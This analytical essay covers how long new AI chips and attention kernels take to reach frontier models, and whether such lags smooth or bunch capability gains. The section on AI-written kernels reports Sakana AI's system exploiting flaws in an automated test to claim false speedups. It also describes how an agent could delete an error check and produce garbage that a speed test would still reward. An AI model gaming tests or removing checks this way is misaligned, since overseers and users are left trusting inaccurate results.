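On the H100, however, FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35% utilisation. The chip could run matrix multiplications in the background, but the kernel waited for each one to finish. FlashAttention-3 (July 2024) split the threads into loaders, which fetch data, and workers, which multiply. It also ran the softmax for one tile during the multiplication for the next. Utilisation rose to as much as 75% on the same chip, and FlashAttention-3 ran at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of FlashAttention-2.

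FlashAttention-4 also computes fewer exponentials, which are a bottleneck on Blackwell. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, earlier versions rescaled the running sum at every tile, while the new one does so only under certain conditions. For training, it pairs groups of threads so that they access shared on-chip memory half as often.

| Version | Chip | Chip in customers' hands | Kernel published | Utilisation in 16-bit numbers |
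|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 2020 | July 2023 | 25–40% before, 50–73% after |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | Autumn 2022 | July 2024 | 35% before, up to 75% after |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | End of 2024 | First half of 2026 | Up to 71% |

The delay between a chip's release and the FlashAttention version that exploited it shrank from about three years to between 12 and 18 months. All three versions reached roughly 70% to 75% of the chip's peak throughput, which suggests a practical ceiling for this operation somewhat above that level. The small gains from later work on Blackwell are consistent with this. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah) describes a kernel that beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% over 24 test cases, though it was 1.5% slower in one kind of case. FlashAttention-4 was only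 up to 1.3 times as fast as the attention kernel in NVIDIA's closed cuDNN library, so customers who used cuDNN had most of the speed earlier than the publication dates suggest.

Training in lower-precision number formats required another round of software work. During training, each of attention's six matrices is used in two multiplications that sum along different directions. Numbers that share a scale must lie along the direction of the sum, so the kernel would ordinarily need two converted copies of every matrix. *FLAMIA* (November 2026) avoids the second copy by giving every 32 consecutive tokens a single scale that is valid in both directions. It appeared almost two years after Blackwell began shipping.

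### Kernels written by AI

Kernel tuning seems well suited to AI, because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and time how long it takes. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best ones. The system sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23% and a FlashAttention kernel by 32%. Google reported that the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. The faster matrix kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the original kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of that time, by Amdahl's law.

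*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models write efficient GPU kernels for 250 machine-learning tasks. A kernel counts only if it gives correct results and runs faster than a chosen threshold. The best models at the time matched ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), a model trained for this work beat PyTorch's compiler on every task in KernelBench's two easier groups and on 92% of tasks in the hardest group.

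These scores exaggerate how much of the lag AI has removed. PyTorch's compiler is a weak baseline because it produces general-purpose code, and FlashAttention-4 is harder to beat. AI systems can also score well by exploiting flaws in automatic tests. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI claimed that its system wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than PyTorch's, and the company admitted that its system had exploited flaws in the test.

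Porting kernels from one maker's chips to another's may benefit more, because the new kernel can be checked against the working one. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that wrote kernels for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta. The system passed all 250 KernelBench tasks and cut development time from weeks to hours. No comparable test covers the kind of porting that AMD's engineers did for V4 Pro, where many operations were new and the fast version for one chip relied on circuits the other lacks.

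AI already helps with research kernels. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* used generative AI to write code, run experiments and analyse the data, and its author checked the measurements. SemiAnalysis' account of TileRT finds that coding agents speed up tuning within known templates, but that new kinds of transformation still need an expert. A single never-ending kernel also makes the usual timing tools less useful, so an agent has less feedback to learn from.

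The best evidence from inside a frontier laboratory is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models, which is currently among their hardest work. If the rate for serving code rises as fast as the overall rate did, forecasts based on past lags will overestimate future ones.

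One kernel in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM was written for internal token representations of 4,096 numbers, as in earlier DeepSeek models, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. The program stopped with an error message, and NVIDIA's engineers deleted the check that produced it. The model then ran without an error but produced garbage. Shan and colleagues reported that it took about a week for anyone to notice, and that they wrote the fix themselves. An agent told to get rid of an error message could easily do the same, and a speed test alone would reward it.

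## Which chips trained and served frontier models, and when

Frontier developers start using a chip long before anyone has finished tuning its kernels. The first leading models known to have trained on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 came out before FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3, the kernels that brought those chips close to their maximum performance. These models appeared roughly a year after the chips became available, and the largest training runs on those chips followed more than a year after that. Serving a large model to millions of people can take just as long. Construction, manufacturing and training runs seem to account for most of this time, but developers disclose so little about their hardware that any breakdown is rough.

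### When chips leave the frontier

Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at publication. For each commercial accelerator, Epoch measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Release means the first day anyone could rent, use or buy the chip, according to Epoch's hardware database guide, so pre-orders do not count.

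For the five chips from the V100 onward that Epoch could assess, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The median was 2.6 years for seven older chips and 2.7 for all twelve. Epoch puts more weight on the newer chips because they trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for the older ones.

The median is fragile because it is based on only five chips. Epoch could identify the chips behind 64 of 88 frontier models, and nine of the other 24 might have changed the result. Epoch also left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again, which probably makes the median somewhat too short. Companies often publish a model weeks or months after training ends, which makes the median slightly too long.

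More importantly for this subject, the study measures when a chip last trained a frontier model. If one chip trains its first frontier model six months after release and another takes two years, but both train their last after 3.9 years, Epoch's method gives them the same lifespan, although the second has four times the lag. The figure helps in deciding how long a data centre's chips will stay useful, but a forecaster also needs the date of first use.

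### When they arrive

The date of a chip's first frontier model can be estimated from Epoch AI's databases. Frontier models are a subset of the models Epoch AI calls "notable", which it selects for things like benchmark records, citations and numbers of users, so a chip's first notable model gives the earliest possible date. The latest possible date comes from the chip's first well-documented model that was large enough to rank in the top ten. The table takes the earliest dates from Epoch AI's count of notable models by chip and most of the latest dates from its list of the largest training runs.

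| Chip | Available | First notable model | First well-documented top-ten model | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Autumn 2017 | January 2018 | RoBERTa, July 2019 | 3 to 21 months | Chip disclosed |
| TPU v3 | May 2018 (announced) | December 2018 | T5, October 2019 | 7 to 17 months | Chip disclosed |
| A100 | May 2020 | April 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 11 to 17 months | Chip disclosed |
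| TPU v4 | May 2021 (announced) | November 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 6 to 11 months | Chip disclosed |
| H100 | Autumn 2022 | November 2023 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | About 13 months | Chip disclosed, rank inferred |
| Blackwell | End of 2024 | – | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 12 months | Chip partly disclosed, rank inferred |

Inflection-2's rank is a fairly safe inference. Its 5,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times Epoch's estimate for Amazon's Titan, which two months earlier was one of the three largest runs with a known chip count. GPT-5.2's rank is less certain because OpenAI has not published its training compute.

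The Blackwell date also depends on what counts as training on a chip. NVIDIA said that OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on systems that included older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the GB200 NVL72 rack. It said OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, entirely on GB200 racks, which gives a gap of about 14 months. But "trained" might cover only the later stages, if OpenAI started from a base model it had built earlier on other chips.

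A gap of about a year fits every row reasonably well. The two TPU rows are less reliable because Google can use its chips before it announces them. It was already running TPU v4s in 2020, and counting from then would add several months to the gap. Google also trained its game-playing program AlphaZero on second-generation TPUs in December 2017, two months before outsiders could rent one, although AlphaZero's training compute probably fell just short of the top ten.

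Part of each gap is the time it takes to make a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A company that got its chips on the first day, trained for three months and tested for three more would show a six-month gap even with no delay in hardware or software.

### The biggest runs come much later

The first frontier training run on a new chip is usually small compared with later ones. The next table compares the first well-documented top-ten model trained on each NVIDIA chip with the largest later run on that chip listed in Epoch's records.

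| Chip | First top-ten model | Chips used | Largest later run | Chips used | Time from chip's availability to largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | RoBERTa | 1,024 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 10,000 | About 31 months |
| A100 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 4,480 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 25,000 | 34 months |
| H100 | Inflection-2 | 5,000 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 80,000 | About 28 months |

In all three cases the largest run came about two and a half years after the chip and used six to sixteen times as many chips as the first run. Some of the later entries are estimates. An early-2025 snapshot of Epoch's database, *Compute-intensive models*, marks the GPT-4 record as speculative, which in Epoch's scheme means the compute could be off by a factor of 30. The same snapshot listed 100,000 chips and 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3, which Epoch later cut to 80,000 and 3.5 × 10²⁶.

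This pattern matters for estimating how a new chip will affect AI capability. Training runs on the H100 grew sixteenfold within 15 months, which better kernels cannot plausibly explain. Developers had bought more chips and built data centers to house them.

### Why serving can lag training

Training a model requires one large cluster for a few months, while serving it requires enough machines to meet demand at the busiest hour. A developer may therefore be able to train a model on the first racks to arrive but have too few to offer it widely.

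Growth in the number of chips reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate and nobody retires old chips, chips sold in the past six months provide about 37% of total computing power, and those sold in the past year provide 60%. A flagship model that runs well only on a type of system released six months ago could therefore use little more than a third of a typical fleet's computing power, even if every chip sold since then were of that type.

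Memory is the main reason a model might run well only on new systems. A chip's memory has to hold the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which stores results so the model can continue a conversation without reprocessing all of it. A model too big for the pooled memory of one server or rack has to run across several, which are linked by slower connections.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing power on the forum LessWrong, treats the size of this memory pool as the limit on the size of a flagship model. His *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives a formula for that limit, assuming that parameters fill half the memory, the model is split over N systems in sequence, and each user should get up to 80 tokens per second. If speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead, yields three tokens per pass, a pass can take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

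Let T be the time a chip needs to read all its memory once. Reading the parameters takes T/2 in each system, or N × T/2 in total. Each system also reads the caches of the users it is handling at that moment, which is 1/N of the other half, and over all N systems this adds T/2. The condition is then

(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

On a GB200 rack, T is 24 milliseconds, so N can be at most 2. Two racks have about 28 TB of memory, half of which is available for parameters. At half a byte per parameter (4-bit numbers), the limit is about 27 trillion parameters.

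| System | Memory (TB) | T (milliseconds) | Systems in sequence | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | 0.64 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 1.1 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 14 | 24 | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 20 | 36 | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack, 72 chips | 20 | 13 | 4 | 83 |

The move from servers to racks raised the limit about twentyfold, while peak 16-bit throughput per chip roughly doubled. The GB300 row shows that more memory does not always help, because a larger memory also takes longer to read. The limits are upper bounds, since the formula leaves out arithmetic time and most network delays.

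OpenAI's prices give some support to the idea that models too big for one server are expensive to run. Lockwood (2026) notes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that one very large OpenAI model, which seems to be GPT-4.5 from February 2025, cost 15 times more per token at launch than GPT-4o. Lockwood thinks GPT-4o was sized to fit a single H100 server. If OpenAI earned the same margin on both models, the larger one needed about 15 times as many GPUs per token. That assumption is weak, because a company short of GPUs might also raise a price to discourage use. Nesov's formula is consistent with the general picture, though. He guesses that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters, which would have needed five B200 servers in sequence and produced at most 44 tokens per second.

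One reader of Nesov's argument objected that a model evidently need not fit in one pool, since DeepSeek serves DeepSeek-V3 on units of 320 GPUs spread over 40 servers. Nesov accepts the example but doubts that the largest models could work under the same constraints. The InferenceX measurements suggest that both are partly right, since the GB200 rack's lead of up to 4.4 times over B200 servers is a large disadvantage for small pools but one that a company can tolerate.

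### Nesov's timetable against 2026

In late 2025 Nesov estimated that cloud customers get access to a new system 6 to 9 months after its first deliveries, and that building enough of it for a large user base takes another 12 to 18 months, for a total of 18 to 27 months. A system that first appeared in 2024 would therefore support bigger flagship models only in 2026. He compared the roughly 0.5 gigawatts at the two best-known sites that had the new racks with an estimate that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts for serving.

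From this he predicted that OpenAI would keep a relatively small flagship until mid to late 2026. It would probably release a bigger model earlier, but limit demand with high prices or usage limits. He thought Google and Anthropic might have models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026, because Google's Ironwood TPUs pool about 50 TB of memory in their smallest configuration.

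The first prediction was roughly right, though its date was somewhat later than the actual one. After GPT-5.3-Codex in February, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and NVIDIA reported that it runs on GB200 racks. That was about 16 months after Blackwell reached customers in volume, slightly sooner than the low end of Nesov's range. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), paying subscribers got it first. This is consistent with a shortage of racks, but it is also ordinary commercial practice. OpenAI delayed access for software developers to finish its cybersecurity safeguards.

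These events confirm when OpenAI moved its flagship to racks, but not that the flagship grew. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 responds as quickly as GPT-5.4, which could mean either that better hardware offset an increase in size or that the size increased little. GPT-4.5 is also hard for the theory to explain. If scarce racks were its only problem, OpenAI could have brought it back with newer reasoning training once racks were plentiful, and Nesov himself has no explanation for why that did not happen.

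Google's and Anthropic's models are harder to check because neither company publishes parameter counts. Ironwood became generally available in November 2025, according to Lynskey's teaching slides, *Google TPUs Series*. Epoch found that the total computing power of TPUs made with Broadcom and shipped each quarter doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Many of those chips were probably still being installed in the autumn. In 2026, Nesov estimated that the year's largest models have about 10 trillion parameters, at the low end of what he had expected earlier.

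His 2026 essay also assumes a shorter timetable, with build-out far enough along one year after a system's release, where the 2025 version implied about two. Blackwell took between one and two years. For Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, this moves the first large user base from late 2028 or 2029 to some time in 2028.

### Buildings, factories and software

Epoch AI has estimated how long developers wait for each kind of computing capacity, measuring lead time from planning a project to deploying the model.

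| What the developer has to do | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

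Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. xAI was an exception, finishing its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 H100s in 122 days. Developers can also start building data centers before a chip ships, just as programmers can start writing kernels, so a two-year lead time does not produce a two-year lag. For example, construction at the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024, before Blackwell shipped in volume.

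Chip production itself ramps up fairly quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the B300, a later Blackwell chip, already brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. But NVIDIA earns that revenue when it sells a chip, which may then wait months for a building, power and cooling. Asked whether unreliable early racks caused most of the delay, Nesov attributed it to limited factory and labour capacity, and to integration and construction work. Suppliers cannot make everything at once, so the first fifth of a generation is ready well before the rest.

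Serving software for Blackwell was ready before the racks were. In August 2025, eight months after volume shipments began, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open models trained on H100s. NVIDIA had already tuned them to produce up to 1.5 million tokens per second on a GB200 rack. This is an imperfect test because each model fits on a single GPU and does not need the rack's pooled memory.

The 16 months between Blackwell's volume shipments and GPT-5.5 can be roughly divided by cause. Cloud access took about four months, until spring 2025. If training and testing took five, about seven remain for build-out. On these figures, physical causes (cloud access and build-out) explain about two-thirds of the gap, and making the model explains the rest. Software could have been the bottleneck for at most a quarter of the gap, the four months between cloud access and gpt-oss, and racks were still scarce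 during that time.

This split understates software's contribution in one respect. Buildings are the bottleneck, but better kernels let each rack serve more users, so a developer can reach a large user base with fewer of them. The 1.7-fold gain from six weeks of tuning DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B200 equals about seven months of capacity growth at 2.5 times a year.

### What developers leave out

These estimates depend on a few disclosures. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of about 4,000 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found no mention of the training chips for more than 40% of the models, but they searched with automated rules and a language model, so they probably missed some disclosures. They also note that Epoch has hardware data for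 only 38% of the closed models it lists as notable, and that some of this data comes from outside reports.

In Epoch's data, counting an undisclosed late model would lengthen a chip's recorded lifespan, and counting an undisclosed early one would shorten its first-use gap. The gaps in the first table are therefore more likely to be too long than too short, apart from the uncertainty about when Google first used its own chips.

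Supplier announcements are a selective substitute, because NVIDIA has a reason to publicise a model trained on its newest racks and little reason to mention one that ran on older chips. OpenAI said of GPT-5.2, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that H100s, H200s and GB200 racks "underpin OpenAI's at-scale training infrastructure". The statement does not give each chip's share of the model's training. If a developer released a frontier model in June 2025 that was trained on Blackwell, without disclosing the hardware, the real gap for that generation was six months, half the figure in the table.

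## Whether lags smooth capability gains or bunch them

New NVIDIA and Google chips have taken roughly a year to reach frontier models. A constant delay postpones the gains from each chip but doesn't change how fast capability grows. Lags change the shape of progress only when they get longer or shorter, or when the software for a piece of hardware arrives all at once. Since 2023 the main index of AI capability has grown fairly steadily, with one clear change of pace in September 2024 that came with a new way of training models, not a new chip.

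### What a steady lag does

Let h be the logarithm of hardware potential, meaning the computing power that fully adapted software could use. If potential grows by the same factor every year, h rises by the same amount every year, g. In a distributed lag, a share w₁ of users adapts to new hardware after s₁ years, a share w₂ after s₂ years, and so on, with an average delay of T. The logarithm of the computing power in use, u, is then an average of past values of h:

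u(t) = w₁h(t − s₁) + w₂h(t − s₂) + … = h(t) − gT

The second step works because h was g × s lower s years ago and the delays average T. Use therefore grows at the same rate as potential and stays a constant gT behind it.

The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, so g is ln 2.5, or 0.92. With an average lag of 1.5 years, gT is 1.37, and potential is about four times use (e^1.37). If the lag falls to half a year, the ratio falls to 1.6. Users get a one-time gain of a factor of 2.5, and growth then returns to its old rate.

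That gain can look like a lasting acceleration while it is happening. If the lag shrinks from 1.5 years to 0.5 over two years, use grows about 16-fold (2.5³) instead of 6-fold (2.5²). Someone watching only the results would see almost fourfold growth a year for two years, then a slowdown with no apparent cause. If the lag instead lengthens by six months in a year, use grows only 1.6-fold that year.

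The fourfold gap comes from averaging the logarithms of users' computing power. Adding up the computing power itself gives a smaller gap, because early adopters count for more. If half the users adapt after one year and half after two, potential computing power is 3.6 times what they use. If delays are exponentially distributed, with most users quick and a few very slow, the gap is 1 + gT, or 2.4 times, and cutting the average lag to half a year increases the computing power used by only a factor of 1.6.

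### Tenfold, by instalments or all at once

Hardware does not arrive smoothly, though, and how its software arrives matters more than the average delay. Suppose a new machine is ten times faster than the old one, and programmers finish four software improvements to exploit it, one every six months. In the first case, the improvements are independent, and each multiplies speed by 1.8. In the second, a job has four equally long stages, and each improvement makes one stage ten times faster. In the third, nothing gets faster until all four improvements are ready.

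| Months after release | Independent improvements | Four stages of one job | All four needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8× | 1.3× | 1× |
| 12 | 3.2× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 18 | 5.6× | 3.1× | 1× |
| 24 | 10× | 10× | 10× |

The middle column again shows the effect of Amdahl's law. After three improvements, the untouched stage takes up 77% of the running time, so the last improvement more than triples the speed. Gains in programs with several bottlenecks therefore bunch somewhat, even when programmers work at a constant pace. This happened with attention on Blackwell, where faster matrix multiplication helped little until someone reduced the time spent on exponentials.

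Needing all four improvements at once also makes the wait longer. If each takes a year on average, with exponentially distributed finishing times, the slowest takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1 years. The chance that all four are ready within a year is only 16%.

The largest jumps come when computing power grows for years before someone finds the idea needed to use it. At 2.5 times a year, computing power grows 39-fold in four years. Once the idea is found, a team that can get enough machines can use all of that growth at once. In the long run, the amount of computing power used is the same as if the idea had come earlier, so bunching changes when the gains come but not their eventual size.

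A jump in one program can also look small in a broader measure. If ten kinds of task each get a tenfold speedup on different dates over two years, their average speed on a logarithmic scale rises in ten small steps.

### The case for bunching

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, he bases his chapter on the speed of an AI takeoff on the idea that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. He concluded that a fast or medium-speed takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

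Overhangs are one reason he thought recalcitrance might be low. If the first human-level program needs little hardware, its owners can cheaply buy much more. If the program reads quickly but has not yet read the internet, it can learn a lot in a short time from this "content overhang".

A related argument is that a developer that finishes training a model can run very many copies of it, because training takes far more computing power than running the model, as hippke also pointed out in *Measuring hardware overhang*. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens in two months. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, so the same cluster could in principle have generated 45 trillion tokens in the next two months, or about 900,000 simultaneous streams at ten tokens per second. Limits on memory bandwidth would cut the number of copies a lot, but it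 would clearly still be very large. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, people used to call this ability to run many copies "overhang" more often than they do now.

Such a jump increases the number of copies of a model, and would matter most if the model could do valuable work on its own. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an answer on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the danger that such a model could design better algorithms and chips. An AI that at first took up much of the world's computing power might soon lead to a thousand faster ones.

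Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a similar possibility that requires no new chips. Once AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than they now have human ones. Software improvements could then raise the capability of existing hardware very quickly, because nobody would have to build factories first. In the arithmetic above, the lag would shrink towards zero, and new software would also make old chips useful in ways that nobody had counted as part of their potential.

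Slow recognition of good ideas is another reason to expect jumps. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an Alignment Forum discussion, one participant summarised Paul Christiano's view that human evolution jumped because natural selection was a clumsy optimiser. On this view, human progress should be smoother because people aim directly at useful abilities. The participant replied that people are clumsy too, and can take a long time to notice a breakthrough while an overhang builds up. Neural networks on GPUs are a fair example, since the images, graphics cards and code for something like AlexNet were all available by early 2011.

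Steve Newman places the overhang further back in the supply chain. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026), published in his newsletter Second Thoughts, he describes what already existed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could switch quickly to other designs. Vast amounts of text were digital, and most office work took place on computers. Newman compares this with the 1990s, when the Web spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

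He estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or about 4.8 times a year. He puts the recent pace at a doubling every seven months, or 3.3 times a year. The slowdown fits his view that the industry is using up the overhang. Unlike Bostrom's overhang, his consisted of factories that could have made AI chips. Turning that capacity into chips took years of orders and construction, and the thousandfold increase reached developers in quarterly deliveries.

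### Would a pause end in a jump?

The most practical dispute about overhangs concerns a pause in AI development. If governments stopped large training runs for several years while chips kept improving, developers could use all the new hardware at once when the pause ended. Some people concluded that it was safer to keep going, because the best AI systems would then always need a large share of the world's computers and no single breakthrough could release a backlog. If Anyone Builds It reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly.

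In one version of the argument, from an online debate, a three-year pause would span three generations of gaming GPUs, each four times better than the last, for a factor of 64. Algorithms would improve by another factor of 64, and developers' budgets would grow eightfold, so the first training run after the pause would effectively be about 32,000 times larger.

The hardware factor is too high. NVIDIA released the RTX 3090 in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so three years cover about one and a half generations. At a fourfold gain per generation, that gives a factor of 8 instead of 64, and the total falls to about 4,000. The algorithms factor also holds only if researchers would keep improving training methods at full speed without testing them on large models. Some problems appear only in large runs, as Patel and Han's argument about training recipes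 suggests, and researchers would still have to solve them afterwards.

Much of the 4,000 would also have arrived without a pause. The important questions are how much of the trend continues through the pause and how quickly developers could then use it. Hardware growth is the easiest part to calculate.

| Growth in the largest available cluster during a three-year pause | Size at the end, relative to the start |
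|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year, as before | 16 times |
| 1.6 times a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale | 4 times |
| No growth | Same size |

Opponents of the overhang argument expect an outcome near the bottom of the table, because NVIDIA and its suppliers plan their factories around expected orders, and AI companies would order less during a pause. Its supporters reply that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs, while people would still pay to use existing models and gamers would still buy graphics cards.

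The middle row seems the most plausible for a pause that companies expected to last. Even sixteenfold growth would equal only about three years of ordinary progress, and whether it came as a jump would depend on how quickly a developer could assemble a large training cluster. Chips serving customers are often spread across many buildings, and to train on them, a developer would have to connect them and take them away from paying users. That could take months, or a year or two if it required a new site.

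On this reasoning, a late pause is riskier than an early one, because once AI systems can do most AI research, small groups could keep improving algorithms on ordinary hardware without waiting for new facilities to be built.

If Anyone Builds It gives two replies that don't depend on the size of the overhang. First, intelligence may have thresholds, so steady growth in inputs might not produce steady growth in effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next but fast by evolutionary standards. Second, releasing smarter systems as fast as possible does not teach anyone how to make them safe.

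It also calls Altman's argument hollow, because he went on to build far more computing capacity. His later conduct does conflict with the argument, since building more chips increases the hardware that a future algorithm could suddenly use, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### The case for smoothing

The main reply to Bostrom is that developers would have used up any readily available resource on the way to human-level AI. Participants in *Superintelligence 6* asked why a program that could read very quickly would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Likewise, they argued, if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, a developer with a mediocre program would already be using a lot of it. This has since happened with language models, which developers trained on much of the public internet years before the models could do a day's work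 unaided.

One answer was that the ability to use a resource might itself appear suddenly. A weak program may be unable to read at all, or the right algorithm may fail completely until every part is correct. Another participant objected that the sudden ability would then need its own explanation, and the overhang can't be that explanation.

A similar argument applies to hardware. For any AI that exploits a hardware overhang, there was probably an earlier one with slightly worse algorithms that exploited slightly less of it. This holds if algorithms improve gradually, as in the first column of the table of improvements. If a single idea separates programs that can use the hardware from programs that can't, the earlier AI gets none of the benefit. Transformers fall between these two cases. Their advantage over LSTMs was large by 2017 and grew with scale, but LSTMs still worked on bigger clusters.

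Christiano's proposal in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points to another reason for smooth gains. If much of software progress is adapting programs to new computers, software can't get far ahead of hardware or fall far behind it. Programmers make these adaptations one at a time as the new computers spread.

According to a calculation from hippke's data, a modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. A team with some twenty years of future chess knowledge would therefore have had a 50-fold advantage on the hardware of the day. That is a big overhang, but a team that found only one or two of those ideas would have gained much less.

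Chess may be a poor guide, however, because choosing a field for its long record excludes fields where a single idea solved the problem. One commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that chess has a long and tidy record because progress was slow. For decades, chess programs improved through many small tricks and faster machines. In other problems, a single paper has cut the necessary computing power by 20 orders of magnitude.

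The hardware itself also arrives in stages. Epoch AI recorded the plan for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, as 100,000 GB200 chips, followed by 200,000 GB300s in 2026 and 400,000 Rubin chips in 2027, though the last stage was still uncertain at the time. When a developer adds chips over several years, its computing capacity rises more gradually than the jump in specifications from one chip to the next.

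The current shortage of computing power is the most recent argument for smoothing. Demand has risen faster than supply because AI agents can work for hours on one request. Newman reports that rents for H100s, which had been falling, rose sharply in 2026, and that AI companies tightened their usage limits. If customers are competing for chips more than three years old, few chips can be idle. AI Impacts' reference page on hardware overhang describes the opposite case, in which software arrives before the hardware is cheap, making the first powerful systems expensive and rare. That seems closer to the situation in 2026.

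But a chip can be busy and still badly used. TileRT, for example, left more than three-quarters of the B200's memory bandwidth unused even at its fastest. In 2020, hippke guessed that future algorithms would get two or three orders of magnitude more out of existing hardware. The guess is based on chess, so the figure deserves little weight. The shortage rules out a large stock of idle chips, but it is almost no evidence of how much a better algorithm could get from the chips that are running.

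The shortage should also shorten lags. When chips are scarce and expensive, a 1.7-fold gain from better kernels is worth more, and companies have reason to assign more engineers to finding it.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts has looked for jumps in many technologies by measuring how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* applies this method to the rating of the best program on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard machines. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating had no jump worth ten or more years of progress. The largest notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

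That jump comes at least partly from how the association tested. Until 2008 it ran every program on a 1.2 GHz Athlon, a processor from about 2000, with 256 MB of memory. That year it moved some programs to a 2.4 GHz quad-core chip with 2 GB. Because the association changed machines only once in several years, gradual hardware progress appeared in its results as a single step.

At the same time, a new version of the chess program Rybka took the lead. hippke thinks the jump is an artefact of this one list, because similar lists don't show it. But Katja Grace, whose 2013 study AI Impacts quotes, found that two other lists also jumped at around that time, even though their hardware stayed the same. She noted that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, about as much as the Swedish jump exceeded the others. Her account, which splits the jump into a real software gain and a step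 that the testers created, is more detailed and probably better.

For image recognition, the same yardstick can be applied to the winning error rates in the ImageNet contest.

| Year | Winner's error | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 15.3% | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

At the 2011 rate of improvement, error would have taken four to six years to fall to AlexNet's level, depending on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or proportionally. AlexNet reached that level in one year, so it was three to five years ahead of the trend. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the trend is based on a single interval.

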